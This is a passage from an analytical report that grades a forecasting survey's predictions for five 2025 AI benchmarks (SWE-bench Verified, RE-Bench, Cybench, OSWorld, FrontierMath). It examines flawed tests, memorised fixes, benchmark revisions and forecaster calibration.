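*AI 2027*, which Eli Lifland and his co-authors published in April 2025, also made a forecast for SWE-bench Verified that was too high, and by more than the survey's. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The record at the end of the year was still four points below the mid-year forecast. The project called progress on this benchmark surprisingly slow and noted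 that the survey had made a similar error.

The two forecasts weren't independent, so their misses are weaker evidence together than they might appear. Lifland helped run the survey, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project took part in it. One of them, Jonas Vollmer, came tenth overall, but the project reports that SWE-bench Verified was his worst question relative to other forecasters, again because he predicted too high a score. People who share an outlook and start from the same 72% tend to make the same mistake. An early snapshot of the copied question on Metaculus showed a forecast of 77.3%, slightly too low, but only four people had contributed.

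### Whether faulty problems held the score down

Epoch AI found all the main arguments for a high forecast broadly right and was slightly puzzled that scores hadn't ended up closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems had kept scores to about 80%, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. It suggested that models might still be unable to solve some of the valid problems, or that the result might be due to chance.

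The estimate of 5% to 10% came from Brand and Denain. They found 85 problems that none of the top five entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid, because the issue was unclear or the tests demanded too much. If the same proportion holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for problems that only one or two of those entries had solved, the total rises to 10%.

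OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, published a larger audit of it on 23 February 2026, after the organisers had resolved the question. The audit covered 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

By OpenAI's percentages, the tests for 49 of the 82 problems were too narrow, meaning they accepted only one way of writing a correct fix. One issue, for instance, is a request for a tool that draws diagrams of code to take account of Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of value each variable holds. The programmer who originally fixed it wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests require a function of that name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that names the function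 differently fails.

In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The problem description covers only one of those bugs, but the tests check for all three. The last seven problems had various other flaws.

If models could never solve any of these 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the median forecast of 88% would have been impossible. A model that scored 80.9% would have solved about 97% of the sound problems, and the respondents' only mistake would have been to assume that every problem was sound.

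But there is good evidence that models have solved some of the flawed problems. Epoch AI found that 87% of problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, 84.4% of problems were solved by at least one of their three patches, which is also slightly more than 83.6%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed problems, only 51 are left, and the highest possible score is about 90%, which is where the more bullish respondents thought the score would level off.

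Epoch AI was therefore right that flawed problems didn't impose a hard limit of 80%, but it was probably wrong to give them so little weight. The median forecast of 88% amounts to 440 solved problems, about 36 more than the 404 implied by the actual result of 80.9%. The 82 flawed problems, which a model could pass only by guessing a name, anticipating an unstated demand or remembering the answer, could easily account for those 36 failures. Repairing the tests would not have turned all of them into successes, because OpenAI had chosen to audit problems that o3 found difficult. Even so, flawed tests look like the largest single reason the forecast was too high.

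The 88% forecast also looks very demanding next to Epoch AI's 87%, because a single model would have had to solve more problems in one attempt than all the models in Epoch AI's runs had solved between them. Companies with better scaffolds could have solved somewhat more. Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it made a major upgrade to its own scaffold in February 2026, after calculating the 87%, and that scores improved significantly.

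### Remembered fixes and patches that only look right

Flawed tests pushed scores down, but some models had seen the problems in training, which pushed their scores up. The issues and their fixes have been public for years, half of them since 2020 or earlier, and AI companies train models on public code. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out memorized details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or fixes. In one case, given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the issue and the fix, including line numbers.

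A model can also pass a flawed test by using memorized information. One Django problem requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for and which someone who knew only the issue could hardly guess. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding a setting of that name around version 4.1, and its patch included the setting.

OpenAI gave examples of fixes that models had remembered but didn't estimate how many points these added, so there is no way to correct the 80.9%. Models had probably seen some of the problems in 2024 too, in which case memory raised the starting score as well as the final one. The survey's rules allowed the organisers to adjust for remembered fixes, but they resolved the question at the unadjusted 80.9%. That seems reasonable, since OpenAI hadn't yet published its findings.

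The tests also let some bad patches through. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmer changed when fixing the issue. A patch can therefore break another part of the project without losing credit. The paper introduces a tool that writes new tests to expose differences in behaviour between a model's patch and the human one.

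In a more direct check, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three of the twelve projects whether they would accept patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected many of them. The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 problems, but METR found that models' pass rates on them were representative of the whole benchmark.

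Because some errors raised the resolved score and others lowered it, it is a poor measure of how well models could program. As with FrontierMath, this doesn't change the resolution, but it leaves open whether respondents overestimated the models. The models may have done better than 80.9% on problems with fair tests, but they would very probably have done worse on bugs they had never seen, with a maintainer judging the patch.

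OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and has asked other companies to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though its page still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited its 731 public tasks and found serious faults in about 30% of them, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

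### RE-Bench: making working code better

SWE-bench Verified scores each problem as solved or not, whereas RE-Bench measures how far a model can improve something that already works. METR created RE-Bench to track whether AI could take over AI research. It has seven tasks, each giving the model working code and a number to improve. In two tasks, the number is a program's running time. In three, it is a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. In the other two, it is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the model's solution wins. The tasks include fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, and speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip.

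METR converts each result to a common scale because seconds, losses and win rates can't be averaged directly. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. In a simplified example, the starting code takes 100 seconds to run and the reference solution takes 40. A model that cuts the running time to 70 seconds has made half the expert's improvement and scores 0.5. A model that cuts it to 30 seconds has saved 70 seconds, compared with the expert's 60, and scores about 1.17.

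The benchmark score is the average over the seven tasks, so a model can reach 1.1 in different ways. It might slightly beat the expert on every task, or score 1.3 on six tasks and make no progress on the seventh, for an average of 1.11.

METR also gave the tasks to skilled machine-learning engineers. With eight hours per task, the median engineer scored 0.66 and an engineer at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. After two hours, the median was 0.05 and the 90th percentile was 0.20.

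Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting score of 0.61 came from the best of 128 half-hour attempts, or 64 hours of work per task. Binksmith and colleagues' notes include a human score for the same amount of time, taken from the best of eight runs of eight hours each. Humans scored 1.27, about twice Claude's score, at an estimated cost of $10,000 compared with Claude's $1,300. Under the median forecast of 1.1, AI would close most of the gap in scores within a year.

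### How respondents arrived at 1.1

Respondents who forecast 1.2 or more on RE-Bench gave reasons similar to those for high forecasts on SWE-bench Verified. They expected companies to optimise heavily for these tasks and reasoning models to be good at them, and they noted that a model gets quick feedback on whether a change has helped. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, though Epoch AI couldn't always tell which data they had used, and different extrapolations led to different forecasts. Those who forecast below 0.9 gave little explanation, and one called their forecast a naive guess.

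Similar reasoning led forecasters to overpredict the SWE-bench Verified score but predict the RE-Bench score almost exactly. One likely cause is that SWE-bench Verified had less room for improvement. Once most of a model's remaining failures there are on flawed problems, becoming much better at fixing bugs raises its score only a little. A RE-Bench score of 1.1 is far below the maximum, so better engineering still raises the score.

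The survey's notes estimated a ceiling for each RE-Bench task: 1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.8 and 1.48. Some respondents forecast more than the average of these, 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit. This is a little harsh on anyone who forecast between 1.82 and 2.0, though forecasts above 2.0 are harder to defend. The ceilings were estimates of what people could achieve within a week, and the notes put the maximum with no time limit at around 2.0.

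### Why 1.13 is a shaky result

By May 2025, METR had reported that OpenAI's o4-mini could beat the median human engineer if it had 32 hours in total, but that result was an average over five tasks, and the survey had asked about all seven. The organisers resolved the question at a final score of 1.13, using a result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Epoch AI, that result also covers only five of the seven tasks. It probably came from Google's own testing, since Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes machine-learning research among the risks the company monitors.

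Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.13 is close to the respondents' forecast of 1.1, but it covers only five of the seven tasks because the resolution has no scores for the other two. If the model had scored 0.5 on each of those two, its average over all seven would be 0.95. If it had scored 1.5 on each, the average would be 1.24. The forecast could therefore have been clearly too high or clearly too low.

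The ceilings differ so much that the choice of tasks matters even for a model that performs equally well on all of them. The average ceiling is 1.54 without the two highest-ceiling tasks and 2.03 without the two lowest. A score of 1.13 is much more impressive when the average ceiling is 1.54.

Respondents were forecasting the best score by any AI system, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were not tested. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that one of them would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro. Testing more models could only have raised the record, so if the five-task average is a fair stand-in for all seven tasks, the median forecast was more likely too low than too high.

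A higher record would also have improved the scores of the people who did worst on this question. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project both made their weakest forecasts, relative to other respondents, on RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than the resolution showed. Traders on Manifold's copy of the question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, also expected more progress. The market listed a 59% probability for a score of 1.2 or more, and only 20% for the range from 1.0 to 1.2, which contained the resolved score. The market was tiny, so these probabilities may reflect the views of very few people. The three forecasters who had answered the Metaculus copy by early 2025 predicted 1.01.

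Even a complete result of 1.13 would be limited evidence about AI's ability to do AI research. Epoch AI points out that the tasks are unusually clean, with quick, clear feedback and little need to handle several things at once. Researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and often have no score for judging whether an idea is any good.

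## Cybersecurity and computer use in 2025: Cybench and OSWorld

The median forecast was clearly below the resolved score on both Cybench and OSWorld. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, respondents expected 62% and the question resolved at 82%. This 20-point miss is real, although an outdated starting score probably caused part of it. On OSWorld, which tests everyday tasks on a desktop computer, respondents expected 60%. The organisers first resolved the question at 66.3% and later corrected this to 72.6%. The resulting 13-point miss is much less certain, because the benchmark's developers overhauled it during the year and the record-setting system made ten attempts at each task.

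### Forty hacking exercises

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In these competitions, teams exploit weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable programs and websites to recover a secret string called a flag, which proves that they succeeded. The tasks cover six categories, including cryptography, web security and forensics.

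For each task, a model gets a short description, some files and a Linux machine with standard security tools. It runs a command, reads the output and continues until it submits a flag or runs out of steps. Zhang and colleagues also wrote questions that guide a model through each task in stages, such as which file contains a mistake. The survey asked about the unguided setting, which omits these questions. A model gets no partial credit for finding the weakness if it can't exploit it.

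Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In August 2024, the best models solved most of the tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less, and none of the longer ones. The measure is rough because team sizes differed between competitions.

The survey's notes listed human performance as 100% because each task had been solved by at least one team. That figure combines the best results of many teams, so any one professional would probably score far lower.

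### A starting score ten points too low

Respondents saw a starting score of 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 18 December 2024, while the survey was open, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests new models, published a higher result. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, by US AISI and UK AISI, reports that o1 solved 45% of the tasks, including three cryptography tasks that none of the older models had solved. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that they hadn't known about this result during the survey. The starting score was therefore the best published result for the first two and a half weeks of the survey and out of date for the remaining month.

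The 45% would have counted under the survey's rules, which allowed up to ten attempts at each task. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* reproduces those rules, including the organisers' reason that competitions usually let teams submit more than one answer. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that o1 had ten attempts at each task and averaged only 35% on a single attempt. The best older model in the institute's test scored 35% with ten attempts. When ten-attempt scores are compared, the notes were therefore ten points, or four tasks, too low.

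Correcting the notes would probably have raised the median forecast by well under ten points, leaving most of the error. The median of 62% was 27 points above the starting score of 35%, and the same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. But a third of respondents had answered before OpenAI announced o3, two days after the institute published its 45% result, so few of them can have seen that result in time.

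Even 45% may have understated what o1 could do. The version tested had trouble using tools, and the institutes spent much less on each task than a human would have cost.

### Why respondents expected only 62%

Epoch AI read the few dozen written rationales for Cybench and suggested two main causes of the low forecasts. Many respondents remarked that the benchmark seemed hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many also thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking exercises might attract scrutiny.

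Respondents had few Cybench results to extrapolate from. The benchmark was only three months old when the survey opened, and the most useful pair of results was 35% for a model released in late October and 45% for one released in early December. The notes left out the second. A straight line through both results would have reached 100% by August 2025, so extrapolation would have helped only people who also expected progress to slow.

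Scores also rose unevenly in 2025. According to a trader on Manifold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, each solved 22 of 39 tasks, or 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, apparently solved about 30 of 37, or 81%. On these figures, a year-end forecast of 62% still looked sensible in May, and most of the unexpected gain came over the next four months.

However, these are all Anthropic models, and OpenAI's may have been ahead in the spring. Nobody had publicly tested o3 on Cybench by May. On OpenAI's own professional-level hacking exercises, o1 had scored 23%, o3 58% and Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, 70%. Binksmith and colleagues therefore expected o3 and Deep Research to score considerably higher than o1 on Cybench.

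The argument about secrecy was relevant because an unpublished score can't become the record. It also looked partly right for a while, since o3 had no public Cybench score. But OpenAI was publishing high scores on its own hacking exercises, so fear of scrutiny doesn't explain the gap well. The argument's main weakness is that one company is enough to set a record. If three leading companies each had a 50% chance of withholding a high score, and decided independently, the chance that all three would withhold is one in eight. The same public worries would affect all three, so the true chance was higher, but government testers could also publish scores. The argument justified lowering a forecast only a little.

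Most of the remaining error therefore probably came from forecasters underestimating how fast models would improve. This fits the results of the AI Futures Project's staff, who did particularly well on Cybench even though their worst forecasts were too high. People who expected fast progress in general seem to have forecast Cybench more accurately, whatever they thought about secrecy.

Soon after the survey closed, a few traders also thought a high score was likely. When Manifold shut down a cash-prize version of the question, apparently in February 2025, its prices implied a 62% chance of a score of 75% or more. This is weak evidence at most, because the market had only seven traders.

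### How Claude Opus 4.5 set the record

The resolution of 82% comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra explains that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the 40 tasks for its own tests, and that the model solved 32 of them. Including the missing task would have changed the score only slightly, to 80% if the model had failed it or 82.5% if it had solved it.

Cotra reports 32 solved tasks but doesn't say how many attempts Anthropic allowed at each. If it allowed fewer than the ten the survey permitted, the best possible score under the survey's rules was higher, and respondents underpredicted by more than 20 points.

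Claude Opus 4.5 may have done better because it remembered solutions from its training data. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions so that models were unlikely to have seen the tasks, and nearly half the tasks were newer than the training data of almost every model they tested. But they published the tasks with working solutions in 2024, and companies trained the models of late 2025 on more recent data. The organisers evidently didn't adjust for this, because 82% is 32 divided by 39. There is no direct evidence of how many solutions Claude Opus 4.5 remembered, if any. About eight would account for the whole 20-point miss.

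### Everyday tasks on a desktop computer

OSWorld has 369 tasks. In each, the model has to carry out an instruction on a virtual Linux computer, using ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or an image editor. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark gives examples such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation and filling the background of an image with green. Half the tasks need six or fewer clicks, keystrokes or text entries. Only 5% need more than fifty, including one in which the model grades a stack of multiple-choice exams and enters the marks in a spreadsheet. About 8% are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to report this.

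When the model finishes, software checks whether the computer is in the right state, regardless of how the model got it there. Most testers skip eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, leaving 361.

A model can receive the contents of the screen in four ways: as screenshots, as a text description of the buttons and other elements (the accessibility tree), as both, or as screenshots with labels that let the model refer to elements (Set-of-Mark). The survey accepted the best score using any of these.

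The benchmark's developers also gave the tasks to computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or the software before. The students completed 72.4% of them, taking a median of about two minutes per task.

The record then rose as follows:

| Date | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | GPT-4 |
| 30 November 2024 | 24.5% | OSCAR with GPT-4o (starting score) |
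| April 2025 | 42.5% | UI-TARS-1.5 |
| August 2025 | 60.8% | CoAct-1 |
| October 2025 | 69.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts |
| December 2025 | 72.6% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts |

The first two scores come from the survey's notes. At the pace between them, about 12 points every seven or eight months, the record would have reached roughly 46% by the end of 2025. The median forecast of 60% therefore implied faster progress. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that by April 2025 the record was about halfway from the starting score to the median forecast, which fits the 42.5% listed on Codesota's *OSWorld*. The record passed the median forecast in early August, almost five months early.

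Epoch AI found that respondents disagreed about why OSWorld was hard. Those with high forecasts saw engineering problems that companies could solve with enough work, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on understanding images, which language models tended to do poorly. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, because a model can do much of the benchmark without the graphical interface. About 15% of tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% a short program can replace much of the clicking. A model that solved all of these would need only about a quarter of the remaining tasks to reach 60%. Epoch AI suspects that few people knew this when the survey was open.

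### Which system scored 72.6%

The corrected resolution uses the score of Agent S3, an agentic framework from the company Simular. An agentic framework is software that combines one or more models in a structured workflow. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results table, dates the 72.6% score to 11 December 2025. Simular (2025) announced it five days later as the first result above the human rate.

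The organisers don't seem to have published a reason for changing the resolution from 66.3%, but they most likely overlooked agentic frameworks at first. The 66.3% figure isn't in the official table and was probably Anthropic's own score for Claude Opus 4.5, which Steel.dev lists as self-reported. The table's default view shows only models working without agentic frameworks, and at least one trader commenting on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* had missed the other results for that reason. The survey allowed any scaffold, and an earlier version of Agent S3 had scored 69.9% in October, so 66.3% was too low from the start.

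The correction doubled the respondents' error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Epoch AI was still using the lower figure when it described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close.

It is debatable whether Agent S3's 72.6% should have counted. Agent S3 attempts each task ten times and picks the attempt that looks best. The survey didn't allow pass@k on OSWorld, because the students had one attempt at each task and couldn't see how it was graded. Agent S3 doesn't quite break this rule, since it chooses an attempt without help from the official grader and gets credit only if that attempt is correct. A trader on Manifold defended the score on similar grounds. But the rules also excluded systematic advantages over the students, who couldn't do a task ten times and hand in their best version.

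The survey's cost limit is a bigger problem. At $30 an hour, two minutes of human work costs $1. Agent S3 could take up to 100 steps in each of its ten attempts, using two of the most expensive models available. Simular's announcement doesn't include a cost, but it seems unlikely that a typical task cost less than $1.

The correction is very small if only single-attempt scores count. Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% on one attempt per task. The best single-attempt score in the official table for 2025 was 67.1%, from a system by the software company UiPath. Using that score, the respondents' error would be about seven points.

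In October, AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported a higher score, 76.26%. The organisers didn't use that score, and the official table of verified results doesn't include it. This seems right, since the result depends on the company's word.

Simular's claim to have passed the human rate rests on one run, which scored 72.6% against the students' 72.4%, a gap smaller than a single task. With one attempt per task, Agent S3's scores typically differed by one or two points between runs. It would be fairer to say that Agent S3 was about level with the students, and even that assumes that both faced the same test.

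### Scoring an old forecast on a new version

They didn't take the same test, because XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that develops OSWorld, released an overhauled version in July 2025. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent two months making roughly 300 fixes.

Many of the faults had caused correct work to be marked wrong. One instruction asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and the grader had to be changed to accept answers that left the blank line between the paragraphs as it was. In another task, the developers had assumed that customising the background of a code editor was impossible, but models found an extension that did it. Other tasks had broken because websites changed. For example, a car-rental site began asking visitors to prove they were human, and an internet speed-test site removed the download button that a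 task relied on.

XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the graders and left the instructions alone where possible, to keep old and new scores comparable. In its review, Epoch AI describes a larger change, with updates to most instructions as well as graders. It also found that the developers had changed another 10% of the instructions since July, that about 10% of tasks depend on live websites, and that about 10% still contain serious errors. Epoch AI concluded that comparisons over time have uncertain value, which is a serious problem for a survey that asked people to forecast how scores would change.

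Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, wrote in a Manifold comment that the question should resolve on their best estimate of the score on the benchmark's original version. He planned to ask the developers for a score and, if that failed, to make his best guess or leave the question unresolved. The organisers instead used 72.6%, an unadjusted score on the new version.

Nobody can say precisely what Agent S3 would have scored on the original version of OSWorld. A trader on Manifold compared two systems that had results on both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on the new version, while OpenAI's computer-using agent scored 33% to 36% on the original and about 31% on the new one. If Agent S3 had gained as much from the update as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its original score would have been about 64%. If it had lost as much as OpenAI's agent, its original score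 would have been about 76%. These estimates are crude because the testers' setups differed as well as the tasks, and the update may not change scores near 70% by the same amount as scores near 30%.

This uncertainty is about as large as the forecast error. Respondents were four to sixteen points too low if Agent S3's ten attempts count. If those attempts don't count, and UiPath's 67.1% is adjusted downwards in the same way as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, the result is about 58% and the median forecast was almost exactly right. Respondents most likely still forecast too low a score, but OSWorld is much weaker evidence than Cybench that they underestimated AI.

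The update also affects the human comparison. The students scored 72.4% on the original tasks, which had vague instructions and faulty graders, and XLANG Lab still used that figure for the new version. Students would probably score higher on the repaired tasks, and if so, Agent S3 had not matched them.

Forecasters who could watch the scores come in did better. In June 2025, after the record had risen well above its starting level but before the benchmark's update, eleven forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gave a median of 72.3%, almost exactly the corrected resolution. However, they too were forecasting a score on the old version.

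### Where the two benchmarks stand in 2026

Cybench has little room left to distinguish the best models, because Claude Opus 4.5 failed only seven of the tasks Anthropic tested. Government evaluators have moved on to harder tests. In 2026, CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, used ExploitBench to evaluate the Chinese model Kimi K3. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known weakness into a complete working attack.

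By August 2026, an agentic framework from Intelligence Indeed had set the official OSWorld record at 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without such a framework. If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, these scores are close to the practical maximum. XLANG Lab has since released OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark of 108 much longer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 5 leads Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, fully completing 44% of the tasks.

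## How accurate the median forecast was when 2025 closed

The median forecast was fairly accurate across the five benchmarks, though on balance too low. On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, it missed by an average of about ten points, while scores rose by an average of 40 points during the year. The optional 80% credible intervals contained the resolved score about 81% of the time, but five related questions are too few to establish that respondents judged their uncertainty well. The median was less accurate on the survey's other questions. Respondents expected about half the AI companies' actual revenue and about three times the public concern that Gallup measured.

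### The five benchmarks side by side

In the table below, the error is the forecast minus the resolution, so a negative error means the forecast was too low. The last column divides the actual rise in the score by the rise that the median respondent predicted, so a value of 2 means the score rose twice as far as predicted.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Resolution | Error | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
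|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | 1.02 |

On Cybench, for example, respondents saw a starting score of 35% and forecast 62%, a gain of 27 points. The actual gain was 47 points, 1.74 times the predicted one. This ratio measures a miss relative to the predicted gain, since missing by seven points is a bigger failure when the predicted gain was ten points than when it was fifty.

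The ratio depends heavily on the starting score, and several of the survey's starting scores were outdated or disputed. If you use the 45% that o1 had scored on Cybench by mid-December 2024, the predicted gain shrinks to 17 points and the actual gain to 37. The ratio rises to 2.18, so the forecast looks worse even though the error is still 20 points. On SWE-bench Verified, starting from o3's 71.7% lowers the ratio from 0.78 to 0.56. On FrontierMath, starting from 24% barely changes the ratio (1.04) because the median was so close to the result.

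The starting scores respondents saw when the survey opened are the fairer baseline for judging them on Cybench. No single baseline is fair to everyone on SWE-bench Verified, because some respondents started from 55% and others from about 72%.

### Is "about right" a fair summary?

The AI Futures Project called the aggregate benchmark forecast "about right". Two of the five forecasts were very close, two were clearly too low and one was somewhat too high. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts missed by an average of 10.1 points. When overpredictions and underpredictions are allowed to cancel, the forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average.

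The median forecast's ten-point error was about a quarter of the average error from forecasting no change, which would have missed by 40 points. That is an easy standard to beat, since hardly anyone expected scores to stand still. Extending past trends is a more demanding comparison, but it works poorly here. On OSWorld, extending the earlier pace gives about 46%, which is 27 points too low. On Cybench, extending the trend from the two best early results gives a score above the maximum of 100%, and even 100% is 18 points too high. FrontierMath had no trend to extend.

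The 2025 survey also did much better than the forecasters whom Jacob Steinhardt's group commissioned in 2021, who forecast about ten months ahead and missed by 38 points on MATH and 11 on MMLU. Some benchmarks and years are harder to forecast than others, so the difference is better evidence that the MATH result was unusual than that the 2025 group was more skilled.

FrontierMath also makes the average error look smaller, because early forecasts that were far too low and late ones that were too high happened to combine into an accurate median. The average error over the four benchmarks would be about 18 points using the early group's forecast of 10% instead of the pooled 40%, and about 12 points using the late group's 50%. The less favourable OSWorld ruling raises the average error, which would be 8.5 points under the organisers' original resolution of 66.3%.

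"About right" therefore seems a little generous, but defensible for a group forecasting a year ahead in a fast-moving field. The AI Futures Project wrote that the result would "naively" indicate that the world is about on track for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. The qualifier matters because one year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't settle when HLMI will arrive. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to be decades away, if they think the benchmarks leave out most of what makes human workers useful.

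### Did respondents know how uncertain they were?

A median can be accurate while the individuals behind it are far too sure of themselves, which is why the survey's optional ranges are worth looking at separately. Epoch AI reported what share of the 80% credible intervals contained the resolved value on each question. Multiplying those shares by the number of valid ranges gives the following counts:

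| Question | Ranges that contained the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 129 of 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 127 of 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 91 of 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 109 of 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 101 of 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 64 of 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 81 of 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges (81.4%) contained the answer, close to the 80% that respondents were aiming for. This match alone does not show that they were well calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

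Calibration can only be judged over many separate predictions, and the 684 ranges were tested against only five answers. If everyone had given a range of 50% to 70% on Cybench, none of the ranges would have contained the answer, but all of them would have if the best model had scored 69%. Neither result would have shown much about how well people judge uncertainty, because a single answer would have determined whether all the ranges were right or wrong.

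Scoring forecasters individually doesn't help much either. A forecaster whose 80% ranges each have an independent 80% chance of containing the result will get at least four out of five right about 74% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose ranges have only a 60% chance will still do so about 34% of the time. You would need dozens of questions to tell the two apart reliably, and more if the questions were related, as these benchmarks are.

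The shares for individual benchmarks still show where people went wrong. On Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, 30% of the ranges missed the result. On FrontierMath, almost a quarter missed even though the median was nearly perfect, probably because many early respondents had centred their ranges near 10%. On RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the ranges contained the result more often than good calibration required, which may mean that people could have given narrower ranges or just that the results happened to fall inside the ones they gave.

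The OSWorld figure may be out of date, because Epoch AI may have calculated it before the organisers corrected the resolution from 66.3% to 72.6%. They made the correction quickly, since a trader cited 72.5% from the survey's own results before Manifold resolved its copy of the question on 17 January 2026. Because the median forecast was 60%, the higher answer would probably fall within fewer forecasters' ranges, though some ranges that had missed would now contain it. Even if the OSWorld share fell to 70%, the pooled figure would still be between 78% and 79%.

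### Carlini's test for overconfidence

Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, judged a similar crowd much less favorably. On 25 November 2024, five days before the 2025 survey opened, he published *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), in which he asked readers to make 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, on subjects including laundry robots, the value of AI companies and the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. He asked for a range that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer, rather than a best guess.

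Before any of the answers were known, Carlini (2025) argued in *AI forecasting retrospective* that his readers were overconfident, based on how much their ranges overlapped. For one question, readers forecast what share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. No value fell within more than half of their ranges, so at least half of the ranges will miss the result, whatever it is, when only a tenth should. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

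A group of good forecasters could fail this test on a single question through bad luck. But bad luck can't explain the failure if ranges that should be right 90% of the time can't achieve that on any question. At least some of the forecasters must be giving ranges that are too narrow. The test can't identify which ones, and it can't show that a group is well calibrated, because ranges that overlap perfectly may all be in the wrong place.

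The benchmark ranges in the 2025 survey mostly pass Carlini's test. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, more than 80% of the ranges included the same value, the one used for scoring. On Cybench and FrontierMath, somewhat fewer than 80% included the value used for scoring, but more might have included a different value.

Several differences between the surveys could explain why one group looks so much more overconfident. Carlini's readers were forecasting two to five years ahead, and people's basic views of AI matter more over that span. They also had to give a range to take part. In the 2025 survey the range was optional, and fewer than four in ten of those who answered a question gave a valid one. People who choose to give a range are probably more used to thinking about uncertainty. AI Digest also gave everyone a starting score and notes on human performance, which would have drawn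 their ranges closer together. It's hard to say which difference mattered most, because the same people didn't answer both surveys.

### How a smaller crowd did on the same questions

Metaculus hosted copies of the survey's questions. The copies opened on 4 December 2024 and, unlike the survey, accepted new forecasts until the end of 2025. They allow a comparison of two crowds on identical questions, though the Metaculus crowd was very small. *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* had five forecasters at an early stage, and the most popular benchmark question ended with 22.

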